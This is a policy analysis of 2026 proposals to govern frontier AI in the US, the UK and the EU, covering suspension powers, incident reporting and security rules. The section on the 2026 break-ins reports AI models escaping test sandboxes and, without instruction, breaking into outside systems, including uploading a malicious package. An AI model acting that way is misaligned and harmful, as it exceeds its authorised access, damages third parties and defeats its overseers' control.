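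The Next Web objects that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. Any emergency power has this problem, but it is worse when the order never expires and an unanswered petition counts as a refusal. De Mooy proposed the opposite rule for model reviews, under which a developer could go ahead if officials missed their deadline. The Kill Switch Act does improve on the FRONTIER Act in one way, by letting a company go to the appeals court on the day it receives the order.

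### What the Center for American Progress, Anthropic and OpenAI propose

The Center for American Progress, which calls the current system de facto licensing, still thinks the president may need a "clear temporary ability to restrict AI models". It wants disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override whenever a president uses such a power. It doesn't say what standard a restriction would have to meet or how many days it could last. Its most useful idea is to apply these safeguards "regardless of the authority used", so that officials could not avoid them by sending an export-control letter. It would also protect open-weight models.

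A congressional override would be hard to write. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by a vote of one chamber and must pass a law, which the president can veto. A president who had restricted a model could therefore veto the bill to release it, and Congress would then need two-thirds of each chamber to enact it. The law could instead end a restriction after 30 days unless Congress approved it, but if Congress deadlocked, the restriction would lapse even on a dangerous model.

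Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by first showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

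Anthropic gains from a rule that would have made the June controls harder to impose. But requiring officials to go to court first has merit, because it forces them to collect their evidence before customers lose the product. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, and they already read secret evidence in surveillance cases. The main worry is that a judge with one day to assess a classified hacking test would probably defer to the officials who ran it.

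In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* called for stronger state and federal rules, with CAISI as the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. The most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a launch. In a later statement, OpenAI wrote that AI-accelerated AI development requires "more than voluntary commitments" and asked for mandatory national rules based on what models can do.

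This would settle whether developers have to take part in testing, but perhaps not whether they have to follow CAISI's advice. Because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, a developer might treat its recommendation as a warning. For "no veto" to hold in practice, Congress would also have to stop other officials from using CAISI's findings to block a launch.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a marked-up critique of OpenAI's plan, finds that the plan relies on undefined terms. For example, the plan does not define "severe risk", which triggers the duties on evaluation, whistleblowing and liability. CAISI would develop the missing measurements later, with the companies it is supposed to measure.

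### Regulating security instead of releases

A law could also set rules for how developers protect their systems without regulating launches. Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, interviewed experts and studied seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear, chemical and health care companies. Their paper, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), describes four ways to get developers to secure their models against theft and misuse.

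| Approach | Who runs it | How it checks | What happens to a company that fails | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | New Commerce Department institute, created by Congress | Inspections, audits and government attempts to break in | Escalating penalties, suspension of operations | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | General Services Administration, which already approves cloud services | Outside assessor and regular scans | It loses its authorisation | Medium |
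| Industry certification | Industry consortium | Outside audit and committee review | It loses its certificate, publicly | Medium-low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | No common check | No formal penalty | Low |

The researchers based the ratings on judgement, not measurement. They also rated the burden on industry as heaviest under government standards and lightest under the two options at the bottom of the table. They recommend choosing according to how dangerous one thinks frontier AI could become. Someone worried about informal governance could also compare how formal the options are. The most demanding option publishes its requirements and gives inspectors legal authority, while the least demanding one relies on the kind of private contact that can turn into pressure. Authorisation for federal use falls between the two, because a company can avoid the rules by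 giving up government sales. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that giving up those sales may be costly.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, urges Congress to take a narrower approach by focusing on risks that have already caused harm and closing gaps in existing law (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, *EFF to Lawmakers*, 2026). The group argues that longstanding practices, such as better monitoring and stronger sandboxing (isolating a program so it can't reach other systems), could have prevented the Hugging Face break-in or made it less serious.

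This approach is appealing because it gives officials little control over launches. An inspector can check whether a test environment has an internet connection without judging whether a model is too capable to release. But OpenAI says its models got past controls that were supposed to isolate them. Ordinary sandboxing may not hold a model that is unusually good at finding flaws, so "established practice" will have to change as models improve. EFF's rule would also do little to stop customers from misusing a dangerous model after release, which was the officials' main worry in June.

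OpenAI has moved some way towards EFF's position. In its second blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October, OpenAI asks governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. It would extend the duty to companies that host models, companies that build products on them, and users.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) goes much further, proposing that federal agencies and national laboratories write a hazard scale for AI within six months, like the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. Independent examiners would then work inside AI companies, as bank examiners do in banks. They might notice problems that a company misses, but their daily contact with its staff could also create expectations without a formal rule, as happens in bank supervision.

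### The 2026 break-ins

The incidents of summer 2026 are probably the best evidence of how well voluntary reporting works. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of models with reduced safeguards when the models escaped their test environment. According to OpenAI, they compromised parts of its research systems and those of Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

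McKinney and Python (2026) report in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* that the victims also included the Australian healthcare system's website. They say developers detected most of the incidents only long afterwards because they did not monitor the tests properly.

Supporters of voluntary reporting can point out that the companies did come forward, and that OpenAI published a long technical report within weeks. The disclosures were good by the standards of most industries, but their timing was worse, since most of the other cases became public only after Hugging Face was in the news. This suggests that the companies either began looking for earlier incidents then or became more willing to talk about them. Without that first case, some victims might never have found out.

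A reporting duty alone would not have fixed this, because developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline starts when a developer has facts that justify a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The Kill Switch Act gives a company 15 days after it becomes aware of an incident. A developer that monitors its tests badly would have fewer reports to file. The duty also needs a rule on monitoring, and EFF's approach could provide one.

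A law's reach also depends on its definitions. California has required reports of "critical safety incidents" since January 2026, but its law counts a loss of control only if the model causes death or injury. Nobody is known to have been hurt in these break-ins, so that part of the law probably did not apply. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement. The Kill Switch Act, despite the timing of its introduction, excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Its text dates from 13 July, before the break-in made the news. A lawyer could argue that a test is no longer structured once the model is inside someone else's network, but the sponsors would do better to rewrite the definition.

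Moran, who co-sponsors the Kill Switch Act, had already written the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in June. It would require developers of models chosen by the government to report incidents to the Commerce Secretary. Reporting duties are popular with people who disagree about most other things, perhaps because they sound modest. But in most of these proposals, whoever receives the reports can also punish the company that files them.

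### Separating reports from enforcement

Under the FRONTIER Act, incident reports go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary must consult before suspending a model. State attorneys general can also choose to receive the reports, and can sue a company for breaking the reporting rules. Under the bill, only people who need the information can have access to it, but there is no limit on its use comparable to the one in the 2015 Sharing Act. The bill exempts the verifiers' assessments from public records requests but does not expressly exempt incident reports. The Kill Switch Act protects nonpublic submissions from records requests but does not stop officials from using them against the company.

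If every sentence in an incident report may become evidence, a company's lawyers will advise it to write as little as possible. That would make the reports less useful, because the most useful part is usually the candid account of what went wrong.

The 2022 law on cyber incident reporting shows how Congress can require companies to report incidents while limiting how governments use the reports. Governments generally may not use information obtained "solely" through a company's report to regulate or penalise that company. They can still act on evidence from another source, so a company can't protect itself from a negligence case by filing a report first. If a company fails to report, CISA can subpoena the information, and officials may then use the answers to enforce other laws, so the company does better by reporting promptly. But the rule implementing the law is still unfinished. The Institute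 for Security and Technology cites the law as a warning because there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident after four years.

Aviation separates the two functions more completely. Since 1976, pilots have sent reports of unsafe events to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, may not use these reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents and crimes. Anonymity would be harder for AI because so few companies build frontier models that a description of an incident would often identify the developer. But the reports could still go to a separate recipient, such as CISA or a technical body outside the Commerce Department, which could pass general lessons on to other developers.

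The law needs an exception for emergencies, so that an official who reads in a report that a model is attacking a hospital can act. It could let officials use a report only to support a formal emergency order. Using the report to privately ask the company to delay its next product would then be a misuse, which an inspector general could investigate.

Employees who report incidents also need protection. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act lets members of the public submit incident reports but leaves out the whistleblower protections of an earlier, broader bill. An engineer could report a hidden break-in and lose their job for it. It seems unwise to close off one of the few other sources of information when the companies missed most of the 2026 incidents for so long.

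The bill could also create a gap in reporting. It would override state rules on incident reports, audits and safety disclosures, including laws in California, New York and Illinois. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, defends the override as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. But the bill does not delay the override, even though the federal reporting channel could take 180 days to open and the duty to publish safety frameworks starts after a year. Congress could prevent the gap by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement begins.

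### Arguments against a statute

Opponents of a statute say it would entrench the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a critic who called the audits in an earlier House draft "aggressive" and objected to its data-sharing rules. The size tiers in the FRONTIER Act partly address this concern. A new laboratory could spend $3 billion on research and still not count as "large" until its revenue exceeded $50 million. That threshold may be too generous, since a model can be dangerous before it has any customers.

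The best reply to the objection that a law would favour large companies is that the informal system favours them at least as much. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on the unpublished testing framework, while smaller developers mostly did not know what was in it. A small company could read a statute for free, even if it had no relationship with the Commerce Secretary. The objection still has some force, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both offering Congress draft rules, and each will presumably prefer requirements it already meets.

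Another objection is that a law would be out of date almost as soon as it passed. The FRONTIER Act, for example, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which may soon miss dangerous models as algorithms improve. The Under Secretary must review the threshold every two years but may only raise it, so lowering it would take another act of Congress. That could take years, judging by the 2015 Sharing Act, whose definitions predate modern AI.

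This is a good argument against putting technical numbers in a statute. It is much weaker against rules on who makes a decision, how quickly, and how it can be appealed, because those rules don't depend on the state of the technology. The Kill Switch Act handles the problem better by having CISA update its definitions every year. Some vagueness would remain, but a company could at least comment on a proposed definition before it takes effect.

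The concern about speech is harder to answer. An administration with the power to suspend models could punish a company whose chatbot criticised the president by suspending its model and citing some danger to the public. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order issued on 1 October could last until 15 November, after an election, without ordinary court review. The bill lets courts hear claims that the law itself is unconstitutional, but does not mention claims that the Secretary used a valid law to punish speech. A court might hear such a claim anyway, because judges usually require very clear language before they accept that Congress has barred constitutional claims, but a developer should not have to depend on that.

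Defenders of the bill can reply that officials already have this power in practice, with fewer limits. A statute that permits suspension only for mass casualties or enormous damage would at least make a political motive easier to expose. But this reply works only if the law also blocks the other ways officials can exercise that power. Without a strong version of section 8(l), a new suspension power would give officials an additional way to threaten companies.

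Opponents also worry that testing models before release could set the United States back in its competition with China. AEI's *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI* recounts this concern, which reportedly influenced Trump in May. It applies to OpenAI's proposal for mandatory testing, depending on how long a test takes, but much less to the FRONTIER Act, which has no waiting period before launch.

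Voluntary cooperation also has advantages. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the leading developers, set up a channel for sharing information about threats before models had today's hacking abilities and before any law required it. The forum's paper *The AI Security Landscape* also mentions more than $10 million for research and evaluations. A legislature would have struggled to describe these threats in advance, and engineers may share an embarrassing finding more readily with a colleague at another company than with a regulator. This cooperation would survive a law that regulated only what the government may do, but it might not survive one that turned every exchange into a compliance task. A light reporting duty with strong limits on how the information may be used therefore looks better than a long list of mandatory disclosures.

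### Britain and the European Union

Britain has kept testing voluntary for three years. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) examines frontier models by agreement and has no power to demand access to one or block its release. In April 2024, Politico reported that most leading developers had not yet given the institute models before release. By June 2026, AISI was spending weeks on Fable's safeguards before Anthropic launched the model. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, AISI writes that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". It wants to work with companies to develop good practice that could later inform formal standards.

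One advantage of the British arrangement is that a developer can show AISI an embarrassing result without showing it to the people who could stop its foreign sales. AISI belongs to the science and technology department, while a different department handles export licences. CAISI, by contrast, shares a department with the export-control officials. The weakness of the British arrangement is that AISI depends on the companies' goodwill. The governing Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but AISI still relied on persuasion in its October post. It could do little if a developer refused its next request.

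The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties but lets companies choose how to meet them. Every provider of a very capable general-purpose model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act does not spell out the methods, but a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 does. Independent experts wrote the code after consulting industry, researchers and civil society. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

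A company that signs the code can use it to show that it meets its legal duties. One that refuses has the same duties but must show some other way that it meets them, so it can expect more questions from the Commission. The code sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents, from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of harm. The Commission can demand information, test a model and, in serious cases, order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and companies can challenge them in the EU's Court of Justice.

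Signing is therefore not voluntary in the way AISI's tests are, because a company that refuses faces a heavier burden of proof. But Meta could read exactly what it was refusing and roughly what the consequences would be. However, the code took most of a year to write and appeared only three weeks before the duties began, which is too slow for an emergency like the one officials believed they faced in June 2026. The code is also largely untested. The Commission's power to fine these companies began only on 2 August 2026, so it is too early to know whether the Commission will treat a company that refused to sign the same as one that signed.
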